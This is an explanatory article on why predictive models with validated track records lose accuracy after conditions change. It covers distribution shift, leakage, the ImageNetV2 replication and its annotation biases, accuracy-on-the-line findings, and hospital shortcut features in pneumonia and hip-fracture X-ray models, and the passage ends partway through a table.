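# Deployed predictive models whose validated track records failed after conditions changed

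## What validation measures and how conditions can change

A predictive model is a rule that uses known facts about a case to estimate something unknown, such as whether a patient will develop an infection, whether a borrower will repay, or what a house will sell for. Most such rules now come from statistics or machine learning, where a computer adjusts the rule until it fits a large set of past cases with known outcomes. Hospitals, banks, retailers and public agencies use the estimates to decide where to direct attention or money. Before a model is used, its developers normally test it on cases it was not fitted to and report the result. That result and the model's later performance in use make up its track record, which people cite as a reason to trust the next prediction.

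A validated model can still make bad predictions later. Google Flu Trends estimated influenza from web searches, but the search terms it used stopped tracking the disease. The Epic Sepsis Model, a hospital alarm for a life-threatening response to infection, made predictions that partly reflected what doctors had already begun to do. Demand forecasts, credit models and the price forecasts behind Zillow's home-buying business all had problems during the COVID-19 pandemic. Such failures are usually attributed to distribution shift, which is any difference between the data used to build or test a model and the data it receives in use. The term covers several quite different mechanisms, and some of the failures have other causes.

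### What a test score estimates

Fitting a model to past cases is called training. A flexible model can fit accidental patterns in its training cases along with the real regularities, which is called overfitting, so its score on those cases tends to be too high. Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) show how large this effect can be in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*. Using data on 20,207 injured patients from a clinical trial, they built models to predict death in hospital from four relevant inputs, such as age and blood pressure, and ten inputs of pure noise. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a model built on all the patients scored 0.815. Models built on small samples and tested on those same samples scored from 0.7 to just under 1.

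Developers train a model on one part of the data and score it on the rest, or they rotate the held-out part through the whole dataset (cross-validation). Both methods are internal validation, because the test cases come from the same source as the training cases. Collins and colleagues object to the common description of the two halves of a random split as independent, since both come from one dataset. Internal validation can expose overfitting but not a peculiarity that runs through the entire source, such as one hospital's practices or the economic conditions in one year.

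External validation tests the finished model on data from another place, time or institution, and is preferably done by people who did not build it. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, explain that the testers apply the model exactly as its developers specified it, without refitting it, and measure its performance. One external test covers only one setting at one time. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023), in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*, argue that nobody should call a model "validated", because patients and measurement procedures differ between places and change over the years. Riley and colleagues agree that validation is never complete, but add that each success in a different setting makes success in an untested one more likely.

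A little notation makes clear what any of these tests estimates. Write x for the inputs, y for the true outcome and f(x) for the prediction, and let the loss L be 1 when the prediction is wrong and 0 when it is right. Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues (2012), in *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification*, give the expected error as

R(f) = ∫ L(y, f(x)) p(x, y) dx dy

Here p(x, y) is the joint distribution, which gives how often each combination of inputs and outcome occurs. The error rate is an average over this distribution, so common cases count for more than rare ones. A test accuracy of 95% estimates a 5% error rate only for the distribution that produced the test cases. Ten times as many test cases from that distribution would make the estimate more precise, but they would not measure the error rate under a different distribution.

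### Measures of performance

Accuracy, the share of predictions that are right, is the simplest measure and often a poor one. If 2% of patients have a disease, a rule that classifies every patient as healthy is 98% accurate.

Many models return a probability, which can be checked for ranking and calibration. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the chance that the model scores a random positive case, one where the outcome occurs, above a random negative one. A good value depends on the field. Riley and colleagues note that 0.8 might be high where strong predictors exist, and 0.6 might be high where prediction is hard. Calibration measures whether the probabilities are right. Among patients to whom a well-calibrated model assigns a 20% risk, about 20 in 100 have the event. Dividing every predicted risk by ten would make the model badly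 calibrated but would not change its AUROC, because the ranking would stay the same.

Van Calster and colleagues describe EuroSCORE, a model that predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. Researchers checked it against 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. Over that period, the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%, while actual mortality fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. The AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85 with no systematic decline, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed that predicted risk had grown to nearly three times actual mortality.

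Other measures apply once a hospital or bank sets a threshold above which the model raises an alarm. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the model flags. Specificity is the share of negative cases that it does not flag. Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are correct, which the people who answer them experience directly.

### How a distribution can shift

The joint distribution splits into factors in two equivalent ways:

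p(x, y) = p(x) p(y|x) = p(y) p(x|y)

In the first product, p(x)p(y|x), p(x) is how common each set of inputs is and p(y|x) is the chance of the outcome given those inputs. In the second, p(y)p(x|y), p(y) is how common the outcome is and p(x|y) is how common each set of inputs is among cases with that outcome. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) recommends the first form for predicting effects from causes and the second for predicting causes from effects. The first form would therefore suit a model that predicts lung cancer from smoking habits, and the second would suit one that diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray.

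**Covariate shift** is a change in p(x) while p(y|x) stays the same. Storkey (2009), in *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning*, gives the example of a public smoking ban, which changes how many people smoke but not the cancer risk of a person with given habits. A model of that risk would still predict as well as before for each person, but its average accuracy could fall because the mix of people has changed.

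Suppose a model is right on 95% of easy cases and 60% of hard ones. In testing, 90% of cases are easy, so its accuracy is 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 60% = 91.5%. In use, only half the cases are easy, and accuracy drops to 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 60% = 77.5%. Accuracy has fallen by 14 percentage points even though the model performs as well as before on each kind of case. If the testers had reported accuracy separately for easy and hard cases, anyone who knew the new mix could have calculated the drop in advance. To do this, the testers would need to know which cases are hard and include enough of them in the test.

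Real drops in accuracy seldom have a single cause. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky, 2023) describes a model that predicts from census data whether a person has a job. Trained in West Virginia, it was 70% accurate there and 61% accurate in Maryland. Maryland may have more of the kinds of people whose employment was already hard to predict in West Virginia. People with the same demographics may have different chances of having a job in the two states. Or Maryland may have kinds of people who hardly appeared in the training data. The paper's method divides the drop among these explanations because each calls for a different repair: reweighting the old data for the first, collecting new data or better inputs for the second, and surveying the missing groups for the third.

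Their method can compare the link between demographics and employment only for kinds of people found in both states. Where old and new inputs do not overlap, the usual definitions give no clear way to tell whether the relation between inputs and outcomes changed. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) tries to solve this by pairing old cases with new ones so that the total distance between paired cases is as small as possible, then comparing outcomes within the pairs.

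**Label shift** is a change in p(y) while p(x|y) stays the same. The outcome becomes more or less frequent, but positive and negative cases each look as they did before. Lipton, Wang and Smola (2018), in *Detecting and Correcting for Label Shift with Black Box Predictors*, use the example of a pneumonia outbreak, in which many more people fall ill but the symptoms are the same. They prove that a model's sensitivity and specificity then stay the same. The model's output depends on the disease only through the inputs, so if sick patients present the same inputs as before, the model flags the same share of them.

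PPV does not carry over. Take an alarm with 80% sensitivity and 90% specificity, and 1,000 patients in each of two hospitals:

| | 10% have the disease | 2% have the disease |
|---|---|---|
| Sick patients | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms (80% of the sick) | 80 | 16 |
| Healthy patients | 900 | 980 |
| False alarms (10% of the healthy) | 90 | 98 |
| PPV | 80 / 170, about 47% | 16 / 114, about 14% |

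About half of the alarms are correct where the disease is common, but only one in seven is where it is rare, and staff there may well start to ignore them. Most of the standard measures do not reflect this difference. Sensitivity, specificity and AUROC are identical in the two hospitals, and accuracy rises slightly, from 89% to 89.8%. Calibration gets worse, because the model's probabilities still reflect the old frequency. Storkey points out that this is easy to correct if the new frequency is known. The correction keeps what the model has learned about how sick and healthy people look and puts the new frequency into Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

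This arithmetic rests on a strong assumption, and some of Van Calster and colleagues' data suggest how that assumption can fail. In a study of ovarian tumours at 17 centres, 26% of patients at specialist cancer centres had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. Every diagnostic model in the study had a lower AUROC outside the specialist centres. Label shift alone would not have changed the AUROC, so the tumours or the patients probably differed in other ways too.

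**Concept shift** is a change in the relation between inputs and outcome. For example, a model might have a single yes-or-no input that is "yes" in half of all cases. At first, the outcome occurs in 90% of the "yes" cases and 10% of the "no" cases. The model predicts the outcome for every "yes" and no outcome for every "no", so it is right 90% of the time. Then the relation reverses, so the outcome occurs in 10% of the "yes" cases and 90% of the "no" cases, and the model's accuracy falls to 10%. The inputs, predictions and outcomes are each still evenly split, so only someone who compared individual predictions with their outcomes would notice the failure. *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing* (2021) uses a similar reversal to show that two tasks can share all their inputs and still conflict directly.

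Milder changes of meaning are more common than complete reversals, which are rare. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues give several medical examples in *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*. Older blood tests for troponin, a protein that injured heart muscle releases, were positive almost only after a heart attack. Newer, more sensitive tests are positive in a variety of conditions, so the same "positive troponin" entry in a patient's record is weaker evidence of a heart attack than it used to be. Moreno-Torres and colleagues reserve the term concept shift for cases where the distribution of inputs, p(x), stays fixed, but in practice the inputs and their meaning often change together.

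The three kinds of shift are less distinct than their definitions suggest. Lipton and colleagues observe that during a pneumonia epidemic, a cough is more likely to mean pneumonia. This changes p(y|x), so an analyst who looked only at coughs and diagnoses could mistake it for concept shift, even though the disease causes coughs just as before. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) finds that, under its assumptions, data alone cannot distinguish covariate shift from label shift, so a statistical test for shift needs outside knowledge of what causes what. The kind of shift also depends on which inputs are used. In *Projection and Projectability*, the philosopher Corfield remarks that if the time and place of each observation counted as inputs, all learning would face covariate shift, because every future case has a date that no training case had. Whether the date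 can safely be left out is a judgement about the subject matter.

### How a good record can mislead

A strong test result followed by poor performance has at least three possible explanations, and only one of them is that the world changed.

**The test result was inflated from the start.** The most common mechanism is leakage, in which a model gets help during testing that it will not have in real use. The model can then fall short of its reported accuracy even if conditions have not changed. In label leakage, the model's inputs contain information about the outcome. *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) cites a study that predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient took drugs for it. Leakage can also come from how researchers divide the data, for example when they put images of the same patient in both the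 training set and the test set. Kapoor and Narayanan found reviews reporting leakage in 17 scientific fields, affecting 294 papers, and they regard this as a lower bound. They also corrected errors in studies that had credited complex models with large gains in predicting civil wars, and found that those models did not perform substantively better than logistic regression, a decades-old method.

**The model moved to a different population.** The original figure may still be correct for the place where it was measured, even if the model performs worse elsewhere. Finlayson and colleagues mention a model of rheumatoid arthritis outcomes, developed from a university hospital's data, whose AUROC was 0.91 in the original evaluation and 0.74 at a public hospital serving poorer patients.

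**Conditions can change after validation even if the model stays in the same place**, because treatments, habits or record-keeping change. When American health care switched to a new system of diagnostic codes, the recorded frequency of one in six diagnostic categories immediately rose or fell by more than 20%, although patients' health had not suddenly changed, according to an analysis of insurance claims that Finlayson and colleagues cite. The model itself can also cause the change. Van Calster and colleagues point out that if doctors act on a warning and prevent the event, the prediction will look wrong afterwards. In spam filtering and fraud detection, people study the model to defeat it.

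More than one of these explanations usually applies to a documented failure. A review of 104 models of heart disease, summarised by Van Calster and colleagues, found a median AUROC of 0.76 in the data used to develop the models and 0.64 in outside data. About a third of the loss arose because patients in the outside data were more alike, which makes them harder to rank. Other differences in patients or measurements may explain some of the rest, but the figure of 0.76 was also probably somewhat too high because it came from the models' own development data.

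Whether a failure reflects an inflated test or a change of population also depends on what the developers claimed. Kapoor and Narayanan count it as leakage when researchers test a model in one location and claim accuracy in others. The same test would have been sound if the researchers had claimed accuracy only for the location they tested.

Retraining on recent data may restore a model's accuracy if the world has changed. But if the original test was inflated, the model never had the accuracy it was credited with, and the same test will give a retrained model the same misleading score. One way to check is to collect new cases from the original source, by the original procedure, and score the unchanged model on them. A large drop in accuracy on these cases is hard to attribute to a new population or era, although repeating a procedure exactly is difficult.

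## Image classifiers tested on newly collected copies of their benchmarks

Image classifiers are the mildest case of a track record failing, because nobody deployed the models anywhere new or meant to change the conditions. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) collected new test images from the sources behind CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, following the original procedures as closely as they could, and tested existing models on them. Every model was less accurate on the new images than on the old ones, by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet.

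An image classifier assigns an image to one class from a fixed list. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, such as cat and truck, and its images are only 32 by 32 pixels. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, including 118 dog breeds. Both benchmarks date from the late 2000s, and researchers competed on them for about a decade. The usual score, top-1 accuracy, is the share of images for which the model's first choice matches the label. Top-5 accuracy counts an image as correct if any of the model's first five choices matches.

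### Rebuilding the test sets

The creators of CIFAR-10 took their pictures from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small images that search engines had returned for about 75,000 nouns, and paid students to pick out the correctly labelled ones. Recht's team drew a new test set of 2,000 images from the same collection, matching CIFAR-10's mix of search keywords within each class. Two graduate students on the team did the work of the original student labellers.

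To build ImageNet, the original researchers searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for candidate images. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then viewed the images in a grid and selected the ones that showed a given class. Recht and colleagues used Flickr photographs uploaded in a similar period, copied the instructions and the 48-image grid format, and had at least ten workers judge each image. They chose 10,000 images, ten per class. They kept both new sets small in case the original creators had left mainly harder images in the sources.

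An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who select it as showing its class. An image that everyone selects is usually an obvious example, while one that few select is confusing or wrongly labelled. The team mixed some original ImageNet images into the grids to measure old and new images under the same conditions. The old ones had an average selection frequency of 0.71. The team then built three test sets from a single pool of candidates, using different rules, and removed incorrect images from each by hand.

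| Test set | Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MatchedFrequency | Same spread of frequencies in each class as the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| Threshold0.7 | Frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| TopImages | The ten highest frequencies in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The headline drop was measured on MatchedFrequency, the set that later researchers call ImageNetV2. If the team had published only TopImages, it would have reported a small improvement. The way the team filtered correctly labelled photographs made a 14-point difference between the two sets. Years of work on convolutional networks, the dominant type of image classifier at the time, had produced about the same gap between the weakest and strongest of those that came after AlexNet, an influential model from 2012.

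The best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, and a weaker network's fell from 93.5% to 85.2%. On ImageNet, the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2% and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. The best ImageNet model's top-5 accuracy dropped from 96% to 90%. The team equates this drop with about five years of progress.

### Overfitting to a reused test set

The obvious suspect was repeated use of the same test images. Researchers try many designs and keep those that score well. After enough rounds, they may have fitted their models to the peculiarities of the test set even though no model ever trained on it. Recht and colleagues split the change in error into three parts:

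L(S) − L(S′) = [L(S) − L(D)] + [L(D) − L(D′)] + [L(D′) − L(S′)]

Here L is the error rate, S is the old test set, D is the distribution it came from, and S′ and D′ are their new counterparts. The first bracket is the effect of tuning models to the old test set, and the second is the effect of any difference between the old and new distributions. The third is chance variation in which new images were drawn. It is too small to explain the drop, because with 10,000 images even a 99.99% confidence interval extends at most 2 percentage points either way.

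A single model's score cannot separate the first two brackets, but the scores of many models can help. Later models came after more rounds of tuning, so overfitting should have affected them most. Their gains on the old images should have shrunk or vanished on the new ones. The opposite happened. These straight lines describe the results well:

- CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7%
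- ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2%

Each point gained on the old ImageNet images came with a 1.11-point gain on the new ones, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. The team concluded that overfitting was unlikely to have caused the drop in accuracy and that the new images were probably slightly harder, perhaps because of small differences in how people had annotated them. Retuning the models and training on part of the new data did not explain the drop either. The team acknowledged that it could not rule out a form of overfitting that affected every model about equally.

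Their own illustration of the straight line suggests another reason for caution. Suppose that the difficulty of images follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and that a model with skill s classifies an image of difficulty τ correctly with probability Φ(s − τ). Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. Averaging over all images gives

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

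If the images become harder on average but vary as much as before, the quantity inside the outer brackets falls by the same amount for every model. If it falls by 0.4, a model that was 80% accurate drops to 67%, while one that was 95% accurate drops only to 89%. The better model loses less only because it started closer to 100%. Harder images alone can therefore produce a slope above 1, and this effect could hide a modest amount of overfitting. Heavy overfitting would still be hard to reconcile with the results.

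### Noise in the selection frequencies

It was still unclear why ImageNetV2 was harder than the original, since the team had matched the two datasets' selection frequencies. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues traced much of the difference to the matching itself. Ten workers give only a rough estimate of how often workers in general would select an image, and choosing images by that estimate introduces a bias.

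They explain the bias with two piles of coins. Coins in the first pile always land heads, and coins in the second are fair. Someone flips every coin ten times and, to match the first pile, keeps only the fair coins that land heads all ten times. About one fair coin in a thousand will qualify. These coins now have the same record as the first pile, but they will land heads only about half the time on the next ten flips.

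Unfiltered Flickr images tend to have lower true selection frequencies than ImageNet images, which had already passed a filter. A high measured frequency for a Flickr image is therefore more likely to be partly luck. In a simplified version of the problem, the true frequencies follow beta distributions, a standard family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. ImageNet's is Beta(α + 1, β) and Flickr's is Beta(α, β). With α = β = 2, the average true frequency is 60% for ImageNet and 50% for Flickr. If seven out of ten workers select an image, Bayes' rule gives an expected true frequency of 10/15, or 66.7%, if it came from ImageNet, and 9/14, or 64.3%, if it came from Flickr. The Flickr image is therefore probably a little harder to classify than an ImageNet image with the same measured frequency.

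When n workers judge each image, the matched test set turns out to be a blend of the two distributions:

p_new(s) = n/(n + α + β) × p_ImageNet(s) + (α + β)/(n + α + β) × p_Flickr(s)

With ten workers and the same values of α and β, the blend is 71% ImageNet and 29% Flickr, and its average true frequency is 57% instead of the intended 60%. With 40 workers, the ImageNet share rises to 91%, but some bias remains with any finite number of workers.

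Engstrom and colleagues measured the real bias by having 40 new workers judge each image in grids that mixed old and new images. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original ImageNet images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. In the earlier measurements, the new images had been slightly ahead, at 73% against 71%. Frequencies for both sets were higher in the new experiment, probably because the team paid more and screened the workers, so the team also went back to the original data. When they repeated the matching with five workers per image instead of ten, the accuracy drop grew from 12 to 14 points, as expected if noise is responsible.

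They then estimated how accurate the models would have been if the true selection frequencies had matched. Their main estimate is that 3.6 points of the original 11.7-point drop would remain, give or take 1.5 points, so the bias would account for 8.1 points, or 69% of the drop. This estimate depends on a statistical model of the true frequencies. Reweighting the new images by their measured frequencies, another method in the paper, leaves 5.7 points, but noise still affects the result. The third method, a standard correction called the jackknife, estimates the bias by leaving out one annotator at a time and leaves 4.6 points. The bias accounts for more than half of the drop by all three methods, but for more than two-thirds only by the most elaborate one, the statistical model.

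The remaining accuracy gap could shrink further, because the correction ignores that some workers are more lenient than others. The original images had also satisfied two generations of annotators, whose standards may have differed, while the new ones had satisfied only one. The corrected slope, which bears on overfitting, is 1.01 ± 0.09, compared with 1.13 ± 0.05 before correction. This means that better models have about the same lead on the new images as on the original ones, rather than a larger lead.

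On this account, much of the drop is a covariate shift, in which harder images became more common. That makes the drop less alarming as evidence about the models, but anyone who expected 83% accuracy on Flickr photographs would still have overestimated it by 11 points on the new images, which were correctly labelled and came from the same website.

### Images with several correct labels and the human comparison

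Top-1 accuracy may also contribute to the drop because it counts only one label as correct, even when a photograph of a desk also shows a laptop and a mug. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) reports that 24% of ImageNetV2 images have two valid labels and another 24% have more than two. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) argues that such images are more common in ImageNetV2 than in the original and that they, rather than real model failures, cause a substantial part of the drop.

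An earlier experiment suggests roughly how large that part might be. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet*, reviewed every distinct prediction that 72 models had made on about 40,000 old and new images, and accepted any label that fitted the picture. Scored this way, the models still lost 5 to 8 percentage points on ImageNetV2, so multiple labels may explain up to about half of the drop. This share cannot simply be added to the share that selection frequency explains. The two may overlap, because workers may well pass over an image in which the named object is only one of several.

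Five of the same researchers also tested themselves. They studied the 1,000 classes, wrote a 400-page guide to telling them apart, and labelled 1,000 old and 1,000 new images in random order. All five were about equally accurate on both sets, with changes ranging from a loss of 0.9 percentage points to a gain of 0.5. The accuracy of the best model, trained on a billion Instagram images, fell from 95.5% to 89.6%.

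With 1,000 images per set, each person's score is uncertain by a percentage point or two, so human accuracy could have dropped slightly. Three of the five people had earlier helped review the labels of these images, although they then did not look at them for six months. The two who had never seen the images showed the same pattern.

This may be compatible with the lower selection frequencies that Engstrom and colleagues measured. The Mechanical Turk workers evidently found the new images less clear, but they were choosing quickly from a grid, whereas the trained labellers took a median of 26 seconds per image and could consult their guide and 100 examples of each class. Knowledge and care may be enough to overcome the additional difficulty. If so, the new images were still recognisable, and the models coped less well than trained people with less typical examples.

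### The relation between old and new accuracy

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that straight lines like those in the 2019 results were common. They trained and tested more than 3,000 models on many pairs of old and new data. They converted each accuracy with the inverse of Φ, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, and fitted a line relating new accuracy to old. For 219 models on ImageNet and ImageNetV2, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation in new accuracy. Old methods such as nearest neighbours, which classifies an image by its resemblance to stored examples, fell on the same lines as modern networks. Training a model longer or on more data from the same source changed both accuracies but kept the model on the line.

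The pattern also held when researchers tested models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 on images from 2016 to 2018. The models' accuracy on the newer images rose almost linearly with their accuracy on the older ones. Earlier studies, including one led by Miller, had found similar relationships using rebuilt test sets for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and SQuAD, a set of questions about passages of text, so the pattern was not limited to photographs.

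Established theory did not predict this. It gives only a limit of the form

|acc(D) − acc(D′)| ≤ d(D, D′)

where d measures how far apart the two distributions are. When they are far apart, the limit allows almost any new accuracy. In practice, new accuracy was often both much lower than old accuracy and highly predictable from it. The prediction requires the line, however, and researchers can draw the line only after testing several models on the new data. Before that, an old score may indicate which model will do better, but not how well it will do.

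Sometimes even the ranking of models is unreliable. Miller and colleagues tested models that detect tumours in images of breast cancer tissue, using samples from a hospital absent from the training data. Models with 95% accuracy on the familiar hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. The hospitals differed in how they stained and scanned the tissue. A version of a wildlife photograph dataset also gave irregular results, as did some artificial distortions of CIFAR-10. With one common kind of random noise, the line relating accuracy on the original and distorted images explained only 44% of the variation. This rose to 93% when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the original images.

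Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that the models that score best on the old data can even score worst on the new data if some training labels are wrong and the inputs include many features unrelated to the outcome.

Models trained on other data can do better on a new test set than the line predicts. When Miller and colleagues applied ImageNet models to CIFAR-10 without training them on it, the models lost less accuracy between the old and new test sets than ordinary CIFAR-10 models did, but they still lost some. The usual drop therefore seems to come partly from fitting the original dataset closely and partly from new images that are harder for any current method.

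### Current models on close variants of a question

The classifiers in these studies are now several generations old. Leading models today answer open questions about text and pictures, and developers seldom judge them by ImageNet accuracy. A related weakness is that a model may answer one question correctly but get a nearly identical one wrong. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tests for this in 18 models from leading developers, using 544 questions that most people find easy. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, an original and three variants. According to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, the variants change the wording, the objects or the layout.

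The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. They averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group. The best, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 92.4%. Errors in visual perception made up 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

Part of the fall comes from requiring several correct answers in a row. A model that is right 97% of the time and makes its mistakes at random will get four in a row right only about 89% of the time (0.97⁴). The lower score therefore does not prove that changing a question makes it harder, but it is more useful to someone who needs a task done correctly every time.

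The selection of questions also limits what readers can infer from the scores. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models had answered it incorrectly at least once in four tries. ImageNet's creators had done the opposite, favoring images on which people agreed. A score on the new exam therefore does not estimate how often models fail on everyday questions, just as an ImageNet score did not estimate accuracy on unfiltered photographs. The exam also has no older counterpart, so it cannot show whether a past score has held up.

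### Warnings visible beforehand

ImageNet's creators explained in their 2009 and 2015 papers that they kept only images that a convincing majority of annotators had selected, so any reader could have inferred that the scores applied to relatively clear examples. There was also evidence that datasets have their own peculiarities. Recht and colleagues cite a 2011 study in which Torralba and Efros trained models on one image dataset and tested them on several others. But none of these papers showed how much accuracy depended on ImageNet's filtering. Recht and colleagues first showed this in 2019 by building three test sets from one pool and comparing the scores.

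Researchers had worried much more about the reuse of test sets, which was equally visible and seems to have done little harm on these two benchmarks. They could not settle the question earlier because they had no second sample from the same distribution. The benchmarks' creators could have provided one by splitting the test images at random and hiding half for several years. A lower score on the hidden half, beyond chance, would then have pointed to overfitting alone. Recht and colleagues knew of no such sample for either benchmark, and they recommend that the creators of future datasets set one aside.

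## Medical models that learned the hospital instead of the disease

In medical data, the source-specific quirks that internal validation misses are often shortcut features, inputs that predict the outcome in the training data for reasons that do not hold elsewhere. Between 2018 and 2020, researchers showed that models for pneumonia, hip fracture and COVID-19 owed much of their accuracy to the hospital, the X-ray machine or how the images had been assembled. Nearly all were research models, so the failures were found in tests rather than in patient care.

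### How a shortcut arises

Hospital staff use portable machines to X-ray patients who are too ill to leave their beds, and the images show traces of the machine as well as the patient's lungs. Training adjusts a model to fit the recorded diagnoses, and using these traces reduces its error just as using a shadow on the lung does. Held-out images from the same hospital contain the same correlation between machine and diagnosis, so the shortcut also raises the model's score in internal validation.

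*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists other known shortcuts, including chest drains, surgeons' ink marks on the skin, and the left and right markers on X-rays. It also notes that networks can use cues that people do not notice.

A small example shows how much a shortcut can add to a score. Two hospitals each contribute 1,000 X-rays, and pneumonia is four times as common at hospital A as at hospital B.

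| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with pneumonia | 400 | 100 | 500 |
| Patients without pneumonia | 600 | 900 | 1,500 |
| Model's score for every patient | 1 | 0 | |

The model's score depends only on the hospital, not on the patient's lungs. Its AUROC is the probability that it ranks a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, with ties counting as half. It ranks the pair correctly when the sick patient comes from A and the healthy one from B, which happens in 0.8 × 0.6 = 48% of pairs. It ranks them wrongly in the reverse case, which happens in 0.2 × 0.4 = 8% of pairs. In the other 44%, both patients come from the same hospital and have the same score, so the AUROC on the pooled data is 0.48 + 0.22 = 0.70. Within either hospital every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, no better than guessing.

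In general, if a is the share of positive cases that come from hospital A and b is the share of negative cases that do, such a model scores

AUROC = 1/2 + (a − b)/2

If every positive case comes from one hospital and every negative case from another, a model can get a perfect score by identifying the hospital, without any information about the disease.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, measured this effect on 158,323 chest X-rays. The images came from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The radiologists' reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images but only 1.2% of the NIH images and 1.0% of the Indiana ones. The team trained the same type of network on NIH images,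 on Mount Sinai images and on both, and used Indiana only for testing. These are the AUROCs on held-out images:

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on both hospitals scored an excellent 0.931 on the pooled test, but within each hospital it did about as well as the model trained only on that hospital's data. Most of the apparent improvement came from comparing Mount Sinai patients with NIH patients. Ranking patients only by their hospital's pneumonia rate, without using the images, scored 0.861 on the pooled test, close to what the formula above gives for these hospitals.

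A version of the network trained to recognise the source hospital correctly identified 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images and 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images. The metal markers that technicians place in the corner of the image were a strong clue, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

To test whether the difference in prevalence was responsible, the team built artificial training sets with 10,000 patients from each hospital and an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. When the rate was 5% at both hospitals, the model scored 0.739 on pooled data and 0.732 in Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the pooled score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Since the total number of sick patients was the same, the rise in the pooled score is hard to explain except by the hospital shortcut.

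The Indiana scores are less certain than the pooled ones because Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases. The jointly trained model's 95% confidence interval there runs from 0.745 to 0.885. That model had the highest Indiana score of the three in the table, so pooling may have helped it somewhat at a new site, but the score was still far below its pooled result of 0.931. Differences in labelling may have contributed to the gap, since the software that processed Mount Sinai's reports counted pneumonia as present even when the radiologist had only raised it as a possibility.

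Training and testing at one hospital does not remove the problem. Within Mount Sinai, a network distinguished portable X-rays taken on the wards from those taken in the emergency department with 100% accuracy, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed the reversal only later, when they looked through the images.

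### Hip fractures and the circumstances of the scan

Hospital departments differ largely in process, such as who orders a scan, how urgently, and on which machine. *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) examined 23,602 hip X-rays, of which 3% showed a fracture. From the image alone, the networks predicted fracture with an AUROC of 0.78. They could also predict all 14 process features tested, including the scanner model (1.00) and whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority (0.79), as well as five patient traits, such as age and a recent fall.

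The team then tested how much of that 0.78 depended on the other information. They kept the model and the fracture images the same but chose comparison images from patients without fractures who were more and more similar to the patients with fractures.

| Comparison patients matched on | AUROC for fracture |
|---|---|
| Nothing (random choice) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| All patient traits, including falls and pain | 0.67 |
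| Patient traits and process features | 0.52 |

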